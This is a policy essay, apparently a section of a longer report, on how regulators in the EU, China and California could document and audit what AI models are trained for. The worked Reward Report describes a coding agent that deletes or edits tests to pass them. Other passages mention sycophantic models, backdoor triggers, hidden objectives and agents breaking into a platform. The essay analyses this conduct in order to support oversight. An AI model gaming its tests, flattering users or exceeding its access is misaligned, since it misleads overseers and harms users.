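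Nor would a limit on episode length prevent training for long-term results. Suppose a developer cuts a 30-day project into one-day episodes and has a grader estimate the probability $V(s)$ that the whole project will succeed from its present state $s$. It rewards each day's work by the change in that estimate:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{29}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big] = V(s_{30})-V(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel. Since $V(s_0)$ is fixed at the start, the total reward depends only on the project's prospects at the end of the month. The developer can truthfully report one-day episodes, while a good enough grader teaches the model to serve a month-long goal. (Russell himself, with Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada, proved a related result about such rewards in 1999.)

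Regulators would also struggle to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable." If tests can't safely identify the dangerous ones, regulators must draw the line by the resources used to build them, which means relying on compute again. The proposal is hard to apply to current training as a general ban, but its reporting duty is more practical. Regulators could require developers to notify them before substantially lengthening training tasks or rewarding a result that arrives weeks later, such as the profit of a business the agent runs.

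### China's ban on making dependence a goal

China's rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban certain objectives. They apply to services offered to the public that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating.

In the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) barred providers from making it a "design goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Article 10 of the final text forbids the same aims as "service goals", according to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The list of stages at which providers must meet safety requirements now begins with deployment rather than design.

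People reading in English could easily miss this, because Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises Article 10 as a duty not to design services for those ends. The new wording gives companies an argument they didn't have under the draft, though it may make no practical difference, since a company that rewards a model for creating dependence will struggle to deny that dependence is a goal of the service.

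Other edits make the company's training goal harder to examine. Under the draft, a provider's safety assessment had to cover its compliance with Articles 8 to 20, which included the bar on dependence. The final list drops that item and covers safety measures, the handling of training data, responses to users in crisis, user numbers, hours of use and several other matters, including a catch-all. An inspector could still examine the training rewards under the catch-all, or under the separate duty in Article 9 to review how algorithms work. The draft also barred providers from training on users' interactions without separate consent. The final rule requires that consent only for interactions containing sensitive personal information, so providers can more easily use ordinary chat logs, which show what keeps people talking.

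In exchange, regulators added a ban on conduct. Article 8 forbids excessive pleasing of users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. On City-Yuwa's wording, officials would apparently have to show that flattery led to dependence and that dependence damaged relationships. They could look for evidence in conversations and in users' lives without inspecting the reward code, but it is difficult to prove what caused a particular person's isolation.

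The scope is also contested. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar services if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Zhang (张, 2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, doubts that distinguishing between types of service is workable, because people also become dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Dong and Wang (董, 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want the rules to define the core concepts with both a general description and a list of examples.

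The rules have already changed what companies offer. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao stopped the affected services before 15 July, according to Segye Ilbo's (세계일보) *‘AI 연인’과 사랑에 빠진 中 청년들…정부가 강제 이별시킨다*, and some users described losing their companions as a forced break-up. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Guo's (郭, 2026) *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, expects the rules to turn companies away from maximising how long users stay. That may happen, but closing a service doesn't show that a company has changed the rewards used to train its models.

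Fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases or when the provider refuses to correct a fault, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

### What California passed and what its governor vetoed

In 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots that had addressed engagement at some stage. SB 243 originally required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025.

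The law that survived deals mainly with warnings and emergencies, and an operator can meet its duties while training its model to keep people talking. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a Chinese compliance guide, lists those duties: operators must disclose that the companion is an AI, publish a protocol on self-harm, remind known minors to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from them. From July 2027, operators must also report annually on their efforts to prevent self-harm.

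The other bill, AB 1064, kept a clause on engagement. It would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, including optimising engagement in a way that overrode their safety guardrails. Newsom vetoed it the same month, saying its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using such products.

The bill's wording partly supports that objection. It would have judged a chatbot by what it might foreseeably do, and hardly any developer can show that a language model is incapable of flattering or clinging to a user. The engagement clause was mild, since it would have allowed a positive $\lambda$ as long as safety took priority. A bill limited to what operators reward and select for would have avoided much of the problem with testing capability, but enforcing it would have required access to training records.

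### When the government's objective is political

China's companion rules also show the main reason to fear this kind of power. The same officials use the same assessments to enforce both the protection from manipulation and the political line. The list that protects users from induced dependence begins by prohibiting content that endangers national security, incites subversion or violates core socialist values, and Article 11 requires training data to conform to those values.

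China's 2023 rules for generative AI extend the requirement to uphold core socialist values to services offered to the public. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, turns such values into numerical targets. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. They must keep at least 500 more that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The second set prevents a developer from passing by having its model avoid politics. A developer that trains its model until it meets these targets is using the state's test as a grader.

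In the United States, President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Vendors may be able to meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions, specifications or evaluations that carry ideological judgements. A company can also decline the contract, whereas China's rules give no such choice to companies that offer services to the public.

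Yet the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so the government defined neutrality partly by naming a view it opposes. A company that sells one model to everyone may change it for all its users to keep federal business. Though the two governments have little in common politically, both described their own preferences as requirements for good AI. Legislators who create a power to set objectives should expect their opponents to hold it one day.

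### How far process rules avoid choosing values

The usual reply is that a regulator can govern the process without prescribing values. It can require a developer to record its rewards, test its graders against its own stated aims and document each change. These duties are the same whether a model is trained to agree with its users or to argue with them. For example, a rule requiring OpenAI to check the sign of the reward before the GPT-2 run described earlier would not have required an official view on what makes good prose.

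The reply holds for errors, which are measured against the developer's own standard, but not for cases where the developer wants the harmful result. Suppose the companion company declares that it values time in the app, tests its predictor of minutes thoroughly and logs every change to $\lambda$. It has followed the process perfectly, and its model still sends messages begging users to stay. Preventing this requires a value judgement, though a widely supported one, that dependence is bad for people.

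The people who run a process can also bring values back into it. China's 2026 ethics review measures are procedural, but reviewers apply criteria that involve values. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (段, 王, 2026), lists them: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The authorities organise a further expert review for research on human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and the lawyers think human-like AI will probably face it. Experts can't judge well-being without some idea of a good life. Officials can also use a record for political ends, by attacking the choices listed in it even if the law forbids none of them.

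In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (辛, 2026) contrasts the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California. She describes the American approach as a procedural defence that treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what intimacy they want from it, and intervenes only against extremes such as self-harm. The Chinese approach, in her account, starts from users' vulnerability and tries to build values into the design. Her contrast is useful, but leaving the decision to users is also a choice about values, and it favours whatever the company has trained the model to encourage.

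Process duties are the safer default because they give officials the least control over what a model says. A legislature that wants a ban can limit the political risk by naming the harm in the statute, requiring officials to prove that the developer trained or selected for it, and giving the agency no power to add objectives to the ban. A ban on training companions to create dependence could meet those conditions, but a general duty to train models in line with national values could not, because officials would decide what those values required.

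## Requiring a written record of what a model is trained for

The EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to record what a model "is designed to optimise for". Under the AI Act, they must include this in the model's technical documentation, along with the key design choices in training and the reasons for them. According to the European Commission, the documentation requirement has applied since 2 August 2025. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

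The Act uses nearly the same phrase in *Annex IV*, its documentation list for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Annex IV also requires the developer to explain why its performance metrics suit the system and to describe relevant changes over the system's life. On this point, the Act requires more from the developer of screening software than from the developer of the general-purpose model that the software may use.

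### The EU's form and who can see it

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and developers that don't sign it must meet the EU AI Act's duties another way. The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form. One field covers the stages of training, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for (400 words recommended). Another covers how and why the developer made those choices (200 words recommended).

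The sample answer for the longer field is exact about pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word using the cross-entropy loss, in a single pass over the data. For post-training, it describes ten passes over a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful. This gives the purpose but omits who supplied the preferences, what instructions they had and whether the developer trained a reward model on them, and a developer could truthfully write the same about a model that had learned to flatter people.

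Signatories hand over the completed form only on request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must give a legal basis and a purpose for its request, and may ask only for the items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets. Signatories must update the form when relevant facts change and keep the old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator could later trace how the developer's description of the model's objective had changed.

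Customers who build products on the model get less information. The form reserves both fields on training choices for authorities. The Act's *Annex XII*, which lists what customers must receive, covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the training objective. A company making a tutoring app can therefore find out how large the model is, but has no clear right to know whether the developer rewarded it for pleasing users. The company can ask, and signatories must normally answer within 14 days if a customer needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The company could argue that a tendency to agree with pupils is a limitation, but the Code doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

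### The safety report for the largest models

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code, developers of models with systemic risk must also write a Safety and Security Model Report. They must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without waiting for a request. They can't redact it unless national security law requires them to. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must provide an interim version in the meantime.

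The report must include a "high-level description" of the training method, the training data and the model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). It must also include the developer's specification of how the model should behave. Most of the rest covers the developer's risk estimates, test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

The Code requires far more detail about tests than about training. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks and the scoring, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The Code doesn't require this for training environments, even though an environment is also a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Extending the requirement to environments would take little work. Five random episodes from the debugging environment described earlier might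 have been enough for a careful reader to notice that metadata in the prompts gave away the answers.

Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of their safety mitigations for the AI Office. These would presumably include a reward that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but not a reward for keeping customers satisfied, even though the latter may influence the model's behaviour just as much. The record is therefore likely to cover safety rewards more fully than rewards that give regulators more reason to worry.

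### What California requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires a developer above the compute threshold to publish a transparency report on its website with each new or substantially modified model. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

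The training objective isn't on the list. "Intended uses" comes closest, but the companion company in the earlier example could write "friendly conversation" there no matter how much weight its training gave to minutes spent in the app. Large developers also explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", which seems a fair description of how it treats training objectives.

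Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, in which it records the results of its risk assessments and safeguards. The framework doesn't mention rewards or graders. OpenAI may still describe them to the AI Office, but neither regime has led it to commit publicly to doing so.

### Reward Reports, field by field

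A more useful template already exists in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, where Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) turned the proposal from their policy paper into a document with six sections. These cover basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

The section on intent matters most for an overseer. It starts with the purpose of the system, how far ahead it plans and why the designers chose to train it by reward instead of writing rules by hand. It then lists the metrics in the reward and the reasons for choosing them. If the designers tune the system with a metric that isn't in the reward, they must list that too. This would catch the company in the previous section that never rewarded engagement but released whichever version users spent longest with.

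Designers then list the metrics they monitor for oversight but don't reward, and explain why they left them out. There is often a good reason, because once a metric is in the reward, training pushes the model to raise it by any available means, and it stops being an independent check. The last field on intent covers known failures, including past reward hacking in the same kind of work and what the designers have done to avoid it. Elsewhere in the report, they explain how they measured each part of the reward and chose its weight.

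The maintenance section gives the date of the next review, lists events that should trigger an earlier one, and includes a changelog of what changed, when and why. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference from earlier kinds of documentation. Model cards, the standard summaries of a model's uses and test results, describe a finished model, but a system that its developer keeps retraining needs a record of its changes.

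They tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Working with its designers, they raised questions that the existing model cards left open, such as whether conversation length was a metric, how often Meta would retrain the model, and what outputs would make the company take it offline. Other trial reports covered a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. These all have fewer objectives than a current language model, so the template's success with them is only weak evidence that it would work for a model like NVIDIA's Ultra.

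### A worked report for a coding agent

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it for passing tests. A short Reward Report might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Repair reported bugs in a customer's code without supervision, in attempts of up to two hours |
| In the reward | 1 point if every test in the project's test folder passes, less a penalty that grows with the time taken |
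| Used to choose between versions | Share of repairs that customers accept |
| Watched but not rewarded | Share of attempts that pass a second set of tests, which the agent never sees |
| Known failures | In March the agent deleted tests that it could not pass. Staff blocked deletion. |
| Triggers for a review | A new grader, or a customer complaint about lost data |

The changelog gives two pass rates for each version of the reward.

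| Date | Change | Passed project tests | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | First version | 70% | 54% |
| 9 April | Agent can no longer delete tests | 61% | 57% |
| 20 May | Maximum time penalty raised from 0.05 to 0.2, to cut running costs | 86% | 55% |

The May figures look like progress to anyone who reads only the third column. But if 86 per cent of attempts passed the project's tests and only 55 per cent passed the hidden ones, the share that passed the first set and failed the second is at least

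$$0.86 - 0.55 = 0.31.$$

Dividing by 0.86 shows that at least 36 per cent of the attempts that passed the project's tests, and so earned the point, failed the hidden tests. The same calculation for April gives about 7 per cent.

The date of the jump suggests a cause. Imagine that a genuine repair passes 70 per cent of the time and uses 60 per cent of the time limit, while a trick, such as changing the answer a test expects, passes 65 per cent of the time and uses 5 per cent of the limit. Under the old penalty the genuine repair earned more on average:

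$$0.70 - 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.67 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.65 - 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.65.$$

With the new penalty, the genuine repair scores 0.58 and the trick scores 0.64. Someone who raised the penalty to save money may have made cheating the better strategy without changing the tests.

A reader could find other problems. Staff blocked the agent from deleting tests, but the entry lists no block on editing them. The company chooses between versions by customer acceptance, and customers who see that the tests passed will probably accept a bad repair. Neither review trigger depends on the gap between the two pass rates, so the gap could keep growing without requiring a review.

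None of this proves that the agent cheats. Its repairs might be honest but incomplete, or some of the hidden tests might be wrong, and someone would have to read the attempts to find out. But an inspector could start from the record. On the EU form, the company could truthfully write that it had post-trained the model on software repair to make it more useful to programmers, without revealing any of these problems.

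### Published specifications and constitutions

Some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Under the EU's Code, the Model Report should include similar information, covering the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing text it receives before a conversation begins).

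These documents describe intended behaviour, but a developer can reward something else. OpenAI's specification included a rule against sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. A Reward Report that listed the new reward based on thumbs-up ratings would at least have given readers a reason to ask about flattery.

The two kinds of document can overlap. Anthropic uses its constitution to help produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, so the text affects what training favours. But readers can't tell from a constitution how often a given principle determined a ranking, how much weight those rankings had compared with rewards for working code, or which rewards came from other sources.

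Specifications are still worth having because they are public commitments. A journalist or customer can compare a model's answers with the published rules without access to its training, and a company that changes a rule has to do so in public. These commitments have limited legal force. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company whose model flatters people despite its specification would probably not violate either prohibition.

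An official who had both a specification and a detailed record of the rewards could look for principles that no grader supports and rewards that work against a principle. The AI Office is entitled to see both the specification and the form, but at 400 words the form is unlikely to contain enough detail for this comparison.

### How a record goes wrong

Length is the most obvious problem. NVIDIA used 21 environments in reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Super. If it used all 400 words to describe them and left out pre-training, it would have 19 words for each. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reported synthesising more than 1,800 environments for its V3.2 model in 2025, which would leave less than a quarter of a word for each.

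The 400 words are only a recommendation, but a much longer essay wouldn't help either. A better record would briefly describe each family of environments and include a table with one row per environment, giving the type of grader, its share of the training episodes, the average reward and the date of the last change. The training software has to load every environment and its grader anyway, so it could generate most of the table automatically, which would also make it harder to leave out an environment by accident. An inspector couldn't learn from the table that a prompt leaks the answer, but would know that the environment exists.

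Records also go out of date. The EU form is due when a model goes on the market, and by then the developer may have changed its rewards many times. The rules for updating the Model Report are stronger. Developers must update it if the model's capabilities or propensities change materially, for example through further post-training, and if the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing it. For their most capable models, they must also send a new version every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Each update must include a changelog.

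The weakness of requiring an update to the report when a model's behaviour changes is that the developer has to notice the change. OpenAI has said that its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy when it shipped the GPT-4o update. A company in that position could honestly conclude that no update to its report was due. If the rule instead required a new entry whenever a developer added a reward or changed its weight, the developer would have to make the entry before anyone knew what the change would do. Small adjustments happen constantly during training, so software would have to log those, and staff would explain only the larger ones.

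Developers may also write less because litigants could use the record against them. Gilbert and colleagues welcome that possibility, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the "known failures" field short. Inspectors would probably find that field the most valuable, so a legislature might do well to bar the use of honest entries as proof of fault, while punishing omissions.

### Trade secrets and disclosure to a regulator only

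Developers can reasonably object that rewards and environments are among the most valuable things they own. Good environments take skilled people a long time to build, and a rival with the full set could skip much of that work. Publication can also make a grader less reliable, because hidden tests put online could end up in the training text of the developer's next model, which might then pass by remembering the answers. NVIDIA's openness doesn't resolve the commercial objection, because NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips and benefits when other people build models, so it has less to lose than a company that sells access to its own models.

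The objection is strong for tasks, test code and exact weights, but much weaker for the kind of information in the worked report. A competitor gains little from learning that a coding agent earns a point for passing tests, or that the agent once deleted some tests. Under SB 53, a developer that removes trade secrets from a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit a published Reward Report, since readers could at least see that something was missing.

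Another option is to show the record only to a regulator. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators, but both jurisdictions use both kinds of disclosure. Large developers in California also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's Code also calls for developers to publish summaries of their Model Reports, with sensitive commercial information removed, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

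Confidential disclosure allows much more detail, and a developer is more likely to admit a failure to an official than to its competitors. But the record's usefulness then depends on the officials who read it. The AI Office has to know enough to request the right part of the form, and it can't request everything just to see what is there. Outside researchers, who often find faults in models first, couldn't check the record. If officials missed the 31-point gap in the coding agent's record, nobody else outside the company could spot it.

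Splitting the record into a public version and a fuller one for the regulator would address most of these problems. The developer would publish the model's purpose, the kinds of metric used in its rewards, the metrics the developer monitors and the failures it has repaired. The regulator would receive the whole table of environments, with weights, sample episodes and unrepaired failures, on a fixed schedule instead of on request. Customers should be entitled to the public version, plus details of any reward likely to affect their use of the model. For the tutoring company, that would include a reward for agreeing with the user.

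## Giving inspectors access to the training set-up

An official who read the coding agent's record in the previous section would have good reason to suspect cheating. To find out, the official would have to read some of the attempts, run the grader and ask the staff why they raised the time penalty. The developer can refuse unless a law, a contract or a public promise obliges it to cooperate.

### What each level of access shows

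*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls in between and might include the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Outside-the-box access covers the model's surroundings, such as its source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

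An auditor can have all of a model's weights and still lack outside-the-box access, which includes access to the training code. This is the paper's most important point for an inspector of objectives, because the graders are in that code and nobody can determine them from the weights.

Suppose an inspector suspects the companion company of training its chatbot to keep users talking. With black-box access, the inspector poses as different users and says goodnight 200 times, and the chatbot begs them to stay 70 times. This shows that the chatbot does it, but not why. The cause could be a reward for minutes spent chatting, romantic fiction in the pre-training text or a line in the system prompt. If the chatbot never begs, the inspector learns even less. Betley and colleagues' model, which misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared, would have passed a test like this.

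White-box access allows stronger tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. The auditor trains a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that difference. The companion's inspector could use the same method to look for a prediction of how long the user will stay. Finding one would suggest that the model tries to make users stay longer, though a model can represent a quantity without trying to increase it. Casper and colleagues also concede that these methods are imperfect.

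With the training code, the inspector can read that $\lambda$ was 0.05. But CoinRun showed that a reward doesn't determine what a model learns, so the inspector still has to test the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because outputs are concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Few experiments have tested whether it is sufficient. In one exercise at Anthropic, three teams with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a fourth team that could only query the model did not.

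### What an inspector should request

| Item | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| A list of all training environments, with dates and shares of episodes | Otherwise the developer decides which ones the inspector knows about |
| Grader code, including the instructions for any language model used as a grader | It determines what scores well |
| Reward models, the human judgements behind them and the raters' instructions | The code of a reward model doesn't reveal what it prefers |
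| The tasks and data in each environment | Leaked answers, or a coin that is always on the right, won't appear in the grader |
| Run settings, including reward weights, penalties and filters | A sound grader does harm with the wrong weight or a reversed sign |
| The version history of all these files | Developers change rewards during a run |
| Complete episodes with their scores | They show which behaviour earned reward in practice |
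| Checkpoints from before and after each stage | The inspector can trace a change in behaviour to the stage that produced it |
| The teacher models behind any imitation stage, and their rewards | Code that rewards resemblance doesn't show what the teacher learned |
| The measures used to choose a version for release | A company can select for something it never rewards |
| Internal test results, incident reports and messages about reward changes | They may show that staff knew one measure was standing in for another |
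| Private interviews with the people who built the graders | Code rarely explains why someone wrote it |

The inspector should choose the episodes at random from the full log, because a developer asked for "representative examples" may in good faith send tidy ones.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI and found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This would have been hard to find without checkpoints, because a test of the final model might have shown the preference but not its growth.

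An inspector also has to run tests. The quickest way to find out whether the coding agent's grader rewards cheating is to submit a repair that edits the expected answers and see whether it earns the point. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that this access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

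An inspector with only two days on site should probably start with the list of environments, the version history and the release measures. They are short, software can produce most of them, and they help the inspector decide which graders and episodes to read.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, and has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

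The AI Office can evaluate the model if the information isn't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". A developer that refuses access or withholds information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

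The Commission's power to request information covers the training set-up, because nothing restricts it to facts about the finished model. It is less clear whether the power to evaluate models does too. That power gives access to "the model", and a developer could argue that this includes the source code that runs the model but not the code that trained it. The Commission could avoid that argument by requesting the graders as information, but it would have to link the request to a duty under the Act. That is fairly easy for a model with systemic risk, because its developer must assess what the model tends to do. For a smaller model, the Commission could request graders mainly to check that the documentation describes the objective correctly.

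### State laws in California and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying the first organisations. An executive order then required the state to publish its application criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

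These laws deal with who may audit, but they don't give auditors access to a developer's training code. The order asked a group of experts whether the law should require auditors on site. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Its recommendations include independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

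That would cover training set-ups, but much depends on the drafting. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises what auditors would be entitled to as sufficient access to the models. If a bill used that phrase, a developer could claim that a login was sufficient. A list of items like the one above would be harder to misread. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes a bill.

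A lawsuit might give officials access to training files sooner. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a loss of control in about 80 incidents, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and these could well include records of the rewards used to train those agents.

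Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs writes that the company supports it. How far the audits reach will depend on what the auditor has to confirm. An auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework needs access to the graders only if the framework includes a commitment about them, and OpenAI's doesn't.

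### Embedded evaluators and other voluntary arrangements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Taken at face value, the promise covers almost everything on the request list, although large companies rarely give every employee access to everything.

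OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, with four organisations:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for signs that models undermine their own oversight | Asks directly whether training gave models an incentive to do so |
| METR | Separate assessments of alignment and monitoring | Focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
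| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Examines the tests given after training, not the rewards |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings | Monitors and debugs training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The arrangement extends to the training set-up. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. However, each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees is necessary for the assessor's evaluation. The materials promised for the first stage of Apollo's work include checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions, but the list doesn't mention the graders, which an assessor would need to find out what training rewarded.

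OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. It could withhold almost any grader as intellectual property.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. The published terms make that argument hard to dispute.

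OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed in September. According to OpenAI, the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. An assessor could examine how a company contains and monitors its models without checking what it rewarded them for, so the accord covers training only if a company chooses to include it.

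Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, says its planned work includes supporting outside tests before a model's release, setting rules for incident reports and accrediting auditors. Most of this work concerns finished models, but the body could make access to graders a condition of an accredited audit.

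### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, and they want to be invited back. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

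Shopping can do a lot of damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose there are five auditors, and each would independently fail a certain faulty set-up with probability 0.7. If the state assigns one at random, the developer passes 30 per cent of the time. If the developer can sound out all five and hire whichever is satisfied, it passes with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

Real auditors would tend to notice the same faults, which would make shopping less profitable, but the direction of the effect is clear.

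California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors, and they want it to license auditors and revoke the licences of any who lose their independence. Siegel-Singh would have companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluations, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A common fund would stop developers from paying their evaluators directly, but it does little good if developers can still choose them.

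A government that assigns auditors could also pressure them. Staff at the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises doubts about the centre's independence. As a partial safeguard, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have proposed giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff and letting each group decide what it publishes. To control what is published, a developer or an official would then have to influence all of them.

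### Keeping secrets while opening the code

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect a developer's secrets. Auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. They can also develop a test on a mock model and mock data, then submit it for the developer to run on the real ones. The simplest way to inspect graders and episodes is to read them on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and penalties would cover what auditors remember. Casper and colleagues note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

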